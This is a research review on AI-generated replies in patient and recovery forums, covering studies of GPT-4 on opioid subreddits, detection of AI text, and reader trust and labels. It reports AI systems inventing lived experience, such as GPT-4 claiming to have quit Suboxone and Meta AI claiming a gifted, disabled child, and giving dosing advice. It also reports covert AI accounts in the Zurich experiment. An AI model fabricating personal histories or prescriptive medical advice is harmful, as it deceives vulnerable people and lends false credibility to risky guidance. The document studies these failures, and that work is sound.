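GPT-4 did well on anonymity and on most of the norms about tone. It did worse at fitting replies to a particular person. It gave prescriptive guidance, such as specific doses or schedules for tapering off a medicine, in 34.99% of replies. About 40% of replies offered the wrong kind of support, for example by suggesting medication to someone who had asked how to recover without it. Only 5.14% cited a source, and even those tended to mention "research" or a reputable organisation without naming anything a reader could look up.

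The most striking figure, the 30.02% of replies in which GPT-4 supposedly shared lived experience, is only approximate. Llama 3, which judged the replies, sometimes counted sympathy such as "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim to have been through the same thing. It also misclassified some replies as prescriptive because they repeated a dose that the seeker had mentioned. Models can be good judges of tone. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that three models assessed empathy in text conversations almost as well as experts, and much better than untrained people. Llama 3 seems to have been less reliable at distinguishing sympathy from false claims of personal experience. Still, when the researchers read the replies themselves, they found unmistakable cases of invented experience.

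The prompt probably encouraged GPT-4 to invent those personal histories. It told GPT-4 that it was familiar with online health communities, named and described the subreddit, and asked for a reply suitable for posting there. Most replies on such a subreddit come from people in recovery, so a model asked for a suitable reply will tend to write like one of them. It would probably invent fewer histories for someone who pasted in the same post and asked for advice, and more for a seller who asked it to write as a grateful patient.

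Mittal and colleagues also used an old model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to the AI answers members paste today. The citation figure is especially likely to have changed because many chatbots now search the web, although GPT-5 still fell short on referencing in the r/AskDocs comparison.

A more basic gap is that the judges assessed only GPT-4's replies, so the study has no human baseline. Members break these norms as well. One low-scoring comment in the sample told someone that years on Suboxone were "a weakness", and another laid out a dosing schedule in milligrams. The study helps show how AI answers go wrong in a recovery forum, but not whether they go wrong more often than members' replies.

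### When following a norm does harm

A high score in the table can be undesirable, because community norms developed among people and some make sense only if a person is replying. Three of the researchers, all with clinical expertise in substance use, read the 50 sampled replies for each norm and looked for harm both in replies that followed the norms and in those that broke them.

Lived experience is the clearest example of support that a model can't give. GPT-4 wrote to someone frustrated with Suboxone, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself." Truthful accounts like this are what the community values most, but a model's invented one creates a false sense of solidarity and gives the rest of the reply undeserved credibility. In another reply, GPT-4 described starting on 2 mg, called that a bit high in hindsight, and recommended a lower dose. The invented history makes the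 dosing advice more persuasive, and readers can't tell that it is invented. Too low a dose can leave someone in withdrawal, a common reason for returning to opioids.

Validation can be just as risky. When a seeker wanted to stop their medication, GPT-4 answered that the feeling was "completely valid" and did not mention the danger. People who stop these medicines lose their tolerance to opioids, so a relapse is more likely to kill them. The reviewers thought a good supporter would gently ask why the person wanted to stop and, if necessary, steer them towards something safer. A judge that checks only for validation would pass GPT-4's reply, so the 75% in the table includes some replies that validated people who needed to be challenged.

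Some norms conflict with each other. GPT-4 adopted the subreddits' vocabulary, including "addicts" and "clean". Members may use such words about themselves as a joke, but they can be stigmatising when an outsider uses them. The norm against prescriptive advice also has exceptions. The reviewers found replies that hedged so heavily about the benefits and risks of treatment that someone in urgent need of care would not have known what to do.

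The reviewers also describe replies that offered little comfort. When one seeker vented about a clinic, GPT-4 gave a sentence of sympathy and then suggested appealing the decision, trying a patient advocate and getting a second opinion. The advice is sensible, but it sends the person back to the institutions they were upset about. Another seeker, who was tired all the time, asked how long the tiredness would last and got a description of withdrawal symptoms. In other replies, GPT-4 added details that were not in the post. It gave someone who was only considering a taper a schedule of 2 mg for a week and then 1 mg, and assured them that most people could finish in two weeks, although it had no information about their current dose.

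These cases come from a close reading of a small sample, and the reviewers did not count how often each problem occurred, so they are best read as a list of things to watch for. With the right instructions, a current model could easily avoid several of these problems, such as the false claims to have taken the medicine. But the people who post AI answers choose the instructions, and readers never see them.

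### Invented lives on real forums

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked whether anyone with a "2e" child, one who is both academically advanced and disabled, had experience of the city's gifted programmes. The top-ranked comment came from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. It began, "I have a child who is also 2e", and praised the staff of a real, named school (404 Media, *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*). When members confronted it, the chatbot apologised and wrote that it had no experiences or children, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The comments later disappeared. Meta said the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended.

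Fiesler explains that when someone asks "does anyone here have experience with this?", a language model tends to start with somebody's experience because that is the likeliest answer. Fiesler also describes a group near Boston for giving away unwanted things, where Meta AI offered a camera and an air conditioner that did not exist because people in such groups offer items.

Meta's rule for when the chatbot should reply made matters worse. The chatbot joined a conversation if someone tagged it or if a question had gone unanswered for an hour. Silence is discouraging for someone who has just asked for help, but the questions left unanswered for an hour include those that only a few members have the experience to answer, and a chatbot has the least to offer on those. Group administrators could turn the feature off.

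The parents could at least see the name "Meta AI" above the comment. Researchers at the University of Zurich, however, secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a debating subreddit, to test how persuasive the accounts could be. Some posed as people with painful histories, including a rape survivor. The subreddit's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

### Better answers, but not the preferred helper

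AI support may fall short even when a model invents no experience and offers only general advice and kind words. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* For each of 90 questions, they paired a licensed therapist's answer with one from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 70B. The questions and therapists' answers came from Counsel Chat, a public site that covers depression, anxiety, relationships and similar troubles. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists in the United States rated the answers without being told that AI was involved.

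The public rated the models' answers higher on every measure: clarity, answering the question, encouragement, respect and overall liking. Therapists also tended to prefer the models' answers and to find them more professionally acceptable. With only 23 therapists, most of the differences in their ratings would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but all of them favoured the models. The models' answers were longer, hedged more and had a slightly more positive tone. Answers written by therapists were easier to read and used "I" more often.

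Afterwards the researchers asked people whom they would turn to with their own mental health questions. About three-quarters preferred a human therapist, 16% had no preference, and 9% leaned towards a chatbot, though nobody strongly preferred one. The therapists were even more wary. About a quarter would recommend a chatbot for general information about mental health. For the kind of advice patients get in therapy, 4% were somewhat likely to recommend one and 70% were extremely unlikely to.

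These results are compatible because people can admire an answer and still want a helper who will remember them next week and take responsibility for a mistake. The raters also saw the answers without labels, and a label can change how empathetic the same words seem. Some of the therapists' caution concerned safety, which the ratings could not address because the researchers had already screened the answers for harm. One therapist reported that several clients had terrible experiences when they sought help in a crisis and reached a chatbot.

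People's behaviour also differs from their stated preferences. In a poll reported in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, about three in ten American adults under 30 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health in the previous year. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have done so, and nearly 60% of the adults who had consulted a chatbot did not then see a professional. For many of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a forum, or nothing. None of the preference questions covered peers, so it is unclear how many people would choose a fellow patient over a chatbot, or a good chatbot answer over a thread with no replies.

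### AI as a writing aid for peers

Many people on support forums want to help but don't know what to write. AI can help them with the wording while keeping them in the conversation. The best trial of this idea, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a large peer-support platform, between April and September 2021. Everyone received basic training in empathy and then wrote replies to ten old TalkLife posts. A randomly selected 139 of them also got HAILEY, a tool that suggested new sentences and replacements for existing ones. It might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!", and the writer could accept, edit or ignore the change.

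Other TalkLife users who compared the replies found those written with HAILEY more empathetic 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time, with the rest tied. On an automated measure of empathy from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. The researchers report this as a 19.6% increase, which is accurate but sounds larger than a difference of 0.29 points.

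HAILEY raised scores most among participants who said they found writing replies difficult. Their average score was 1.25 without the tool and 1.74 with it. The other participants averaged 1.60 without it and 1.79 with it, so the tool nearly closed the gap between the two groups. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants reported their difficulty after the task, so using the tool could have affected how hard they found it.

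The control group, which had no AI, scored 1.48, while the original TalkLife replies to the same posts had averaged 1.11. That rise is bigger than the one HAILEY added on top. Some of it surely reflects who volunteers for a study and the instruction to write an empathetic reply. But a short lesson in empathy might still deliver much of the benefit, and it would be cheap and carry no risk of a bot's words replacing the writer's own.

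Sharma and colleagues ran the trial outside the live platform and removed posts about suicide and self-harm. The people who wrote the posts never saw the replies, so the trial measured how much empathy the replies expressed, not whether they felt understood.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) set out to build a small model that a community could run on its own computers, so that posts about suicide would not have to go to a technology company. They first trained Mistral 7B on comments from r/SuicideWatch that members had upvoted. Then they showed it pairs of replies to the same post, one popular and one unpopular, so that it would learn to write more like the popular one. A final round of training used ratings from paid participants.

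One version of LLUMI writes a reply from scratch. In the last round of testing, participants scored replies on a five-point scale. For building a connection with the poster, the original Reddit comments averaged 1.94, GPT-5-nano 3.97 and LLUMI 4.06. The differences were similar for empathy and practical guidance. These results suggest that newer models still have the advantage in tone that GPT-4 and its contemporaries had. The size of the gap is less certain. In an earlier round, the Reddit comments averaged 2.69 for connection and LLUMI 3.98, so the gap widened mostly because the Reddit comments scored lower in the last round.

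Votes are also an imperfect training signal. Bystanders cast most of them, and a reply can be popular because it reads well to people who are not in distress. When the researchers tested LLUMI on a separate set of counselling questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 0.10 for unsolicited medical advice, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4, which would be ten answers in a hundred instead of one. Forum members often give each other medical advice, and a model that learns from them may do the same.

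The other version of LLUMI revises a reply that somebody has already written, which is closer to what HAILEY did. Participants preferred LLUMI's revision to the original in 82% of comparisons, and GPT-5-nano's in 85%. But they rated both below the neutral point of 3 out of 5 for keeping the original's voice, with LLUMI at 2.67 and GPT-5-nano at 2.71. LLUMI scored 2.89 for keeping the content. These low scores are unsurprising given how much text the tools added. In the researchers' text analysis, original comments averaged 33 words and LLUMI's revisions 112, so the model wrote most of the revised text.

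### What the helper keeps

When AI helps someone write a reply, that person has still read the post and decided to answer it, and can respond when the seeker writes back. The supporter may also benefit. In the HAILEY trial, 70% of participants felt more confident about giving support afterwards, and one noticed a habit of making suggestions before showing any empathy. If a chatbot answers first, would-be supporters lose the chance to practise giving support.

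AI-assisted replies stay true to the supporter's lived experience only if the supporter checks what the tool adds. Some TalkLife participants ignored HAILEY's suggestions because the suggestions contained wrong assumptions about them. One complained that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing." This is a milder form of the false history in the opioid study, but here the supporter could delete it. A volunteer who is tired or keen to seem relatable might leave it in.

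It is hard to judge from a task of about twenty minutes whether supporters come to rely on such tools. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of it. Fewer than 3% of the participants they classified consulted HAILEY on every post and used what it offered, and 22% never consulted it. However, about 65% of those who consulted it often mainly inserted its sentences directly into their replies, while 18% reworded them. The participants who never used it wrote the least empathetic replies, averaging 1.13. The researchers suggest that the tool could have helped them. But the control group, which had no access to the tool, averaged 1.48, so the people who ignored HAILEY were probably making less effort to begin with.

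Koko, a peer-support service, is the only case here in which people seeking support received the AI-assisted messages. In October 2022 it let its users generate a reply with GPT-3, then edit, send or reject it. The test covered about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. That speed suggests that many supporters did little editing. Morris ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". Koko's numbers come from Morris's posts on Twitter, so they are much weaker evidence than the HAILEY trial.

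The test is better known for the dispute over consent. In January 2023 Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped to write the messages, "it didn't work", and many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris replied that by "people" he meant Koko's own team. He said that users had learned about the bot when they signed up, and that each message carried a note that the sender had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also argued that consent was unnecessary because users had accepted the standard user agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023). No ethics board had reviewed the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that a service for people in such a vulnerable state should be extremely cautious and disclose more than it is required to.

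If the notes appeared as Morris described, Koko told recipients more than most forum members do when they paste in a chatbot's reply. But a line at the end of a message is a weak form of consent for someone in distress, who may have come to the service specifically to hear from another person. It also doesn't tell the recipient how much of the message the other person meant, which is what they would most want to know. Neither Koko nor the two research teams took the tool away after weeks of use to see whether supporters could still write supportive messages without it.

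## Can readers tell an AI answer from a human one?

Readers usually can't tell from the text alone. In most tests with health replies, people identify the author correctly between half and two-thirds of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The best automatic detectors do far better on long English texts, but most forum replies are short, and the detectors tested on short texts do badly.

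### A test with replies from r/AskDocs

*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) reports the test closest to a patient forum. It used six questions from r/AskDocs, three about diabetes and three about back pain, each with a reply from a verified clinician. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, with instructions to write as a doctor replying on a forum and to keep to a limited length. Each of 252 adults in the United Kingdom read three questions about one of the conditions, each with either the human or the AI reply. They judged whether each reply was "definitely" or "possibly" human-written or AI-generated. A "possibly" answer counted as correct if it identified the right source.

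The experiment varied three things in a 2×2×2 design, giving eight groups of about 30 participants. Half read about diabetes and half about back pain. Half had lived experience of the condition they read about, which could mean living with someone who has it. Half also received training, in which they judged three practice replies, learned which ones they had got right, and saw notes on signs of AI writing, such as repetition and needless hedging. The others judged the same practice replies without feedback.

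Participants who read about back pain scored an average of 2.02 out of 3 (67%), better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Those who read about diabetes averaged 1.42 (47%), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.57. That interval includes 1.5, so there is no sign that these readers could tell the replies apart.

Neither training nor lived experience made a detectable difference. The result for lived experience makes sense because someone who has had diabetes for twenty years can judge whether advice about it is sound, but sound advice can come from a doctor or a chatbot. The result for training fits earlier research. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises that research and reports that training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because its margin of error for comparing two halves of the sample was about 7 percentage points.

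The gap between the two conditions may have little to do with the illnesses, because with three questions on each, a couple of unusually convincing AI replies could produce it. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and the researchers removed disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" from its replies. That is less artificial than it sounds, because *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found such a disclaimer in only 10% of ChatGPT's health answers and 60% of Gemini's. A more important limit is that participants saw each reply on its own, whereas on a real forum they could have clicked on the username and read that person's other posts.

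### What readers look for

Shulman and colleagues asked participants why a reply seemed human, or what would make it seem more human. These are the numbers of participants who made each kind of comment about an AI reply.

| Comment about an AI reply | Diabetes | Back pain |
|---|---|---|
| It shows emotion | 29 | 1 |
| It lacks emotion | 7 | 18 |
| It is personal to the question | 13 | 2 |
| It is generic, like a textbook | 18 | 26 |
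| It is too formal | 8 | 16 |
| It repeats itself | 5 | 11 |

The back pain and diabetes groups seem to have used much the same rule, attributing warm, specific writing to a person and stiff, repetitive writing to a machine. One participant was persuaded by "a closeness and a certain intimacy to the language used", while another wanted the writer to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". The rule worked for back pain because GPT-3.5's answers were stiff, but failed for diabetes because the same model's answers came across as warm.

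A model can reproduce all of these cues. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored the empathy of replies to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. Emotion is therefore a poor sign of a human author, and may even indicate an AI one. A model can supply personal detail by repeating what the seeker wrote or by inventing a history of its own, as GPT-4 did in the opioid forums. The person posting the answer can remove formality by asking the model for a casual tone. Repetition was a common fault of older models, so it is becoming a less reliable sign of AI text.

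Judith Donath, whose work Shulman and colleagues draw on, considers a signal reliable when faking it is difficult or not worth the trouble. A long, sympathetic reply used to be a fairly good signal because somebody had to spend ten minutes writing it, but a model can now produce one in seconds. A model can also claim to have a stigmatised illness without the risk a real person takes in admitting to one. A verified clinician's tag and an account with years of consistent posts about the same illness are harder to fake, though neither rules out a pasted AI answer.

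Shulman and colleagues suggest that developers could make chatbots leave human touches out of health answers, so that anyone who wanted to pass one off as their own would have to add them. This would work less well now that a second chatbot can add the warmth in a few seconds. It would also give people who consult a chatbot privately colder answers for no benefit.

### Tests with other models and other readers

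In the best-known early test, from January 2023, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) showed 392 American adults ten questions that patients had sent to a clinician (*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*). The clinician had written five of the answers, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written the other five at about the same length. Participants knew the split was even and earned a bonus for identifying answers correctly. They identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85.7% depending on the question.

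GPT-4 was harder to recognise, at least in couple therapy. In March 2024, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues asked 830 people to judge whether a therapist or GPT-4 had written replies to 18 short descriptions of couples' problems (*When ELIZA meets therapists*, 2025). Participants correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of GPT-4's. The therapists knew they were competing with a machine, and the experiment used only the best replies from each side.

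Wang and colleagues compared therapists with three language models. For each question, members of the public and therapists correctly identified the source of both answers about 45% to 60% of the time. This is unimpressive, because someone who assumed that one answer came from a therapist and the other from a model, and guessed which was which, would be right half the time. The result looks better against the reported chance rate of 16%, but that rate assumes people tick one of five boxes at random for each answer.

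Readers can recognise AI answers much more easily when they look different from human ones. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* by Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), three physicians identified between 98.6% and 100% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about medicines. They saw each one next to an answer by hospital physicians, and the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. A long, tidy reply also stands out in a thread of two-line comments, but the person posting it can avoid this by asking the chatbot to be brief.

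Medical training alone doesn't seem to be enough to tell AI answers from human ones. In one experiment covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, 49 health professionals correctly identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages to patients, but they tended to suspect AI and also attributed half of the doctors' messages to it.

There seems to be no comparable test of patients with health replies from 2025 or 2026 models. The closest evidence is *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on many kinds of content. Most of the results it covers are close to chance, including those for psychological advice. In one of the experiments, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

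Some people are much better at recognising AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes annotators who identified AI-written articles accurately. They used language models often, had worked as writers or editors, and had passed a qualifying test, so they are far from typical forum members. They also had whole articles to read. A large patient forum may well include a few people with this skill, and a moderator who sees pasted chatbot replies every day might develop it. Other members would still have difficulty knowing whose suspicions to believe.

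### How often a suspicion is right

The usefulness of 65% accuracy depends on how common AI answers are. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 replies are AI-written and readers perform as they did in the study by Nov and colleagues. They would flag 65.5% of the AI replies (about 33) and 34.9% of the 950 human replies (about 332). Only 9% of the 365 flagged replies would be AI-written.

In general, if a share p of replies is AI-written, and readers flag a fraction s of those and a fraction e of the human ones, the share of flagged replies that are really AI-written is

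p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·e).

If half the replies are AI-written, the same readers flag about 328 AI replies and 175 human ones, so 65% of their suspicions are right. The readers are no better at telling the two apart, but this share is higher because there are more AI replies to find and fewer human ones to flag by mistake.

These readers knew that half the answers came from a chatbot, and they had to judge every one. Members of a forum where AI is rare would accuse fewer people but also miss more AI replies. Still, people who deliberately look for AI do over-accuse. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a subreddit that judges whether images, videos and other media are AI-generated. Its members were right about 72.3% of 285 posts with a known answer. They missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones.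 That false-alarm rate, about one in three, is nearly the same as in the 2023 test, even though the community pooled its judgement. At these error rates, if only 5% of posts were AI-generated, about 11% of the community's accusations would be right.

Pooling opinions helps most when people make different mistakes. If ten members all distrust a formal tone, they will all mistake a person who writes formally for a chatbot.

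### Automatic detectors on long and short texts

Software can now do much better than most people on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model simply prompted to judge each text, both caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but others have found similarly low error rates. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 older web pages, and it flagged two. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from a benchmark that includes Reddit posts, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error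 rate of about 1%.

The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words. Most forum replies are far shorter, and there is a statistical reason why short texts are harder. Detectors such as Binoculars average a measure of predictability over all the tokens in a text. An average over 10 tokens jumps around much more than an average over 200, just as ten coin tosses often give 70% heads and two hundred almost never do. More short human texts therefore land beyond the cut-off by accident. If a cut-off wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are n₀ tokens long, then for texts of n tokens the share is

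1 − Φ(z·√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. A cut-off with a 1% error rate at 200 tokens has an error rate of about 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length, which is true of Binoculars but not of every detector.

Janga and Zhan (2026) derived this formula in *How Short Is Too Short?* and checked it on news, Wikipedia text and product reviews. They set the detector Binoculars to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. At the same setting, it flagged 16.7% of human texts at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. Using a separate cut-off for each length brings the false alarms back to 5%, but the detector then catches only 22% of AI texts at 50 tokens and 11% at 10, compared with 59% at 200.

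The table applies these rates to the same imaginary forum. Fifty tokens is a little under 40 words.

| Who or what does the flagging | AI replies flagged, out of 50 | Human replies flagged, out of 950 | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if half the replies are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in 2023 | 33 | 332 | 9% | 65% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 11 | 48 | 19% | 81% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 30 | 48 | 38% | 92% |
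| Pangram 4.1, long English texts | 48 or 49 | 0 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

A moderator would want the result in the last row, but it may not hold for a 50-word reply. Janga and Zhan tested only free detectors, on text from two small older models, so Pangram could do much better than Binoculars on short replies. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

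### Edited, translated and second-language posts

Many people write a reply themselves and ask a chatbot to tidy it up, and detectors often flag the result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a language model lightly edited research summaries written by people. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38% to 49%, while neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. The flags were correct in that a model had changed the wording, but a flag doesn't show that a model invented the content, since a patient might describe their own chemotherapy and use a chatbot only to correct the grammar.

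Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for such cases, but it is less dependable than an "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms were rare when only "AI" verdicts were counted. GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted.

Patient forums might find it more useful to ask who supplied a reply's ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who supplied a text's ideas separately from who wrote its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the words, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. This could help to separate AI-assisted replies from AI answers, but nobody has yet tested whether it works on a few sentences about a side effect. It would also not establish that the experience described in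 a reply is true.

Detectors vary widely in how often they mistake second-language writers' work for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a notorious 2023 experiment in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, and the worst detector 100%. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's error rate to 31.6% but lowered another detector's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so it does not reliably prevent false flags. Half of the manuscripts had more than 950 words, and even Binoculars would be less reliable on a short forum post from the same writers.

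Unusual writing by native speakers can cause the same problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* found that a detector flagged 1.7% of Reddit posts by probably autistic writers and 1.2% of the others, even when all posts were cut to 300 words. The detector was built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so the gap may be larger or smaller with current detectors.

Outside English, detectors may miss AI text more often than they flag human text by mistake. Visokay and colleagues report that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of AI texts in other languages, while the free detector they used for most of their work caught 36.3%. That matters for forums like House086, where members write in Chinese. Error rates are hard to find for posts that people write themselves and then machine-translate. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their count of false alarms because they suspected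 that some involved machine translation.

Checking a post with a general chatbot could also reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments and asked who had written them, without letting it search the web. It named the right account for 31% of recent comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, named none of the accounts that had not posted in the same subreddit before. Desai and colleagues did not report results for health forums, where many people use a pseudonym because they don't want an employer or relative to learn of their illness. Regular members would be the easiest to identify, and their long posting histories are also the best evidence that they are real people.

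## Do readers trust AI answers, and does a label change that?

Readers who don't know that AI wrote an answer tend to trust it at least as much as a doctor's reply, even when physicians have rated the answer poorly. An AI label usually lowers readers' trust a little. Its effect on what they do about their health is much less clear, because hardly any studies have measured it.

Studies often don't separate how readers rate an answer, whether they say they trust it, and whether they would act on it. These can differ, since someone may find a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen clear and kind, tell a researcher that they distrust chatbots, and take the ibuprofen anyway. Nearly all the evidence about acting on advice comes from asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

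### Trust in answers with poor grades

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether trust depends on accuracy. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the options. Answers that received at most two "maybes" and never a "no" counted as high-accuracy (56%), and the rest counted as low-accuracy (44%).

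The researchers then picked 30 answers of each kind and 30 doctors' replies. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten exchanges and imagined having asked the questions themselves. They did not know who had written the replies.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
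| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored higher than the doctors' replies on the first three measures. The low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors' replies, and people were about as willing to follow them. Length can't explain these results, because all three kinds of reply averaged between 40 and 47 words.

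The term "low-accuracy" makes the result sound worse than it is, since some of the answers in that group may have been quite good. An answer could be placed there with one "yes" and three "maybes". The physicians who graded the answers also knew that AI had written them, which seems to have made the grading stricter. When six other physicians graded AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

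Still, readers barely distinguished the stronger AI answers from the weaker ones, and one of the published exchanges suggests why. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", and nothing in that answer would alert a layperson to the mistake.

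### The same advice under different names

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) used this method with advice about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told participants that the author was a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. The last description was true, because ChatGPT had drafted the advice and a physician had edited it. The first experiment had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had a representative UK sample of 1,230.

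People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, though no harder to understand. The label naming both a doctor and AI did as badly as the label naming AI alone. In the first experiment, these differences were a little under 0.3 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random reader in the "doctor" group gives a higher rating than a random reader in the "AI" group is

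Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.3 the chance is 58%, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice that they thought involved AI (d of at least 0.31). However, when the researchers offered everyone a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, the label made no significant difference to how many people saved it: 19.3% of the "doctor" group, 18.5% of the "AI" group and 22.9% of the group told about both. Saving a link is very different from taking a medicine, but it was the only thing participants actually did.

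*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of the r/AskDocs questions that Ayers and colleagues had collected, with the replies from physicians and ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply. These are the mean trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

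| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's reply | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Chatbot's reply | 3.94 | 3.58 |

The chatbot's text raised trust by 0.82 points whichever label it carried, and the chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points whoever wrote the text. Ratings of quality and empathy followed the same pattern. People can therefore mark answers down for being labelled as AI and still prefer the ones AI wrote. When the labels were correct, the chatbot's replies scored 3.58 for trust and the other replies scored 3.12. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the same two opposing effects in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40.

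Part of the 0.82 points probably arises because the chatbot's replies were longer. Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked the patient for more information, so their results can't show whether readers trust such replies, which are sometimes the safest.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a July 2025 experiment in which 1,502 American adults read advice for fictional patients and were told it came from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated advice attributed to the nurse as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than advice attributed to the AI nurse (3.13) or ChatGPT (3.21). When asked on a four-point scale whether the patient should take the advice, they gave the nurse 3.36, the AI nurse 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.22.

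Whether the advice matched common sense had a larger effect on answers to that second question. Intuitive advice scored 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were accurate. The gap was widest for a patient with chest discomfort, where the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Readers who judge advice by whether it sounds right can easily accept a plausible mistake, whether or not the advice is labelled.

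Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine considered the AI nurse slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but they found no such link for ChatGPT. Some people turn to patient forums because doctors have failed to help them, so the usual preference for human clinicians may be weaker there.

### Comfort that nobody feels

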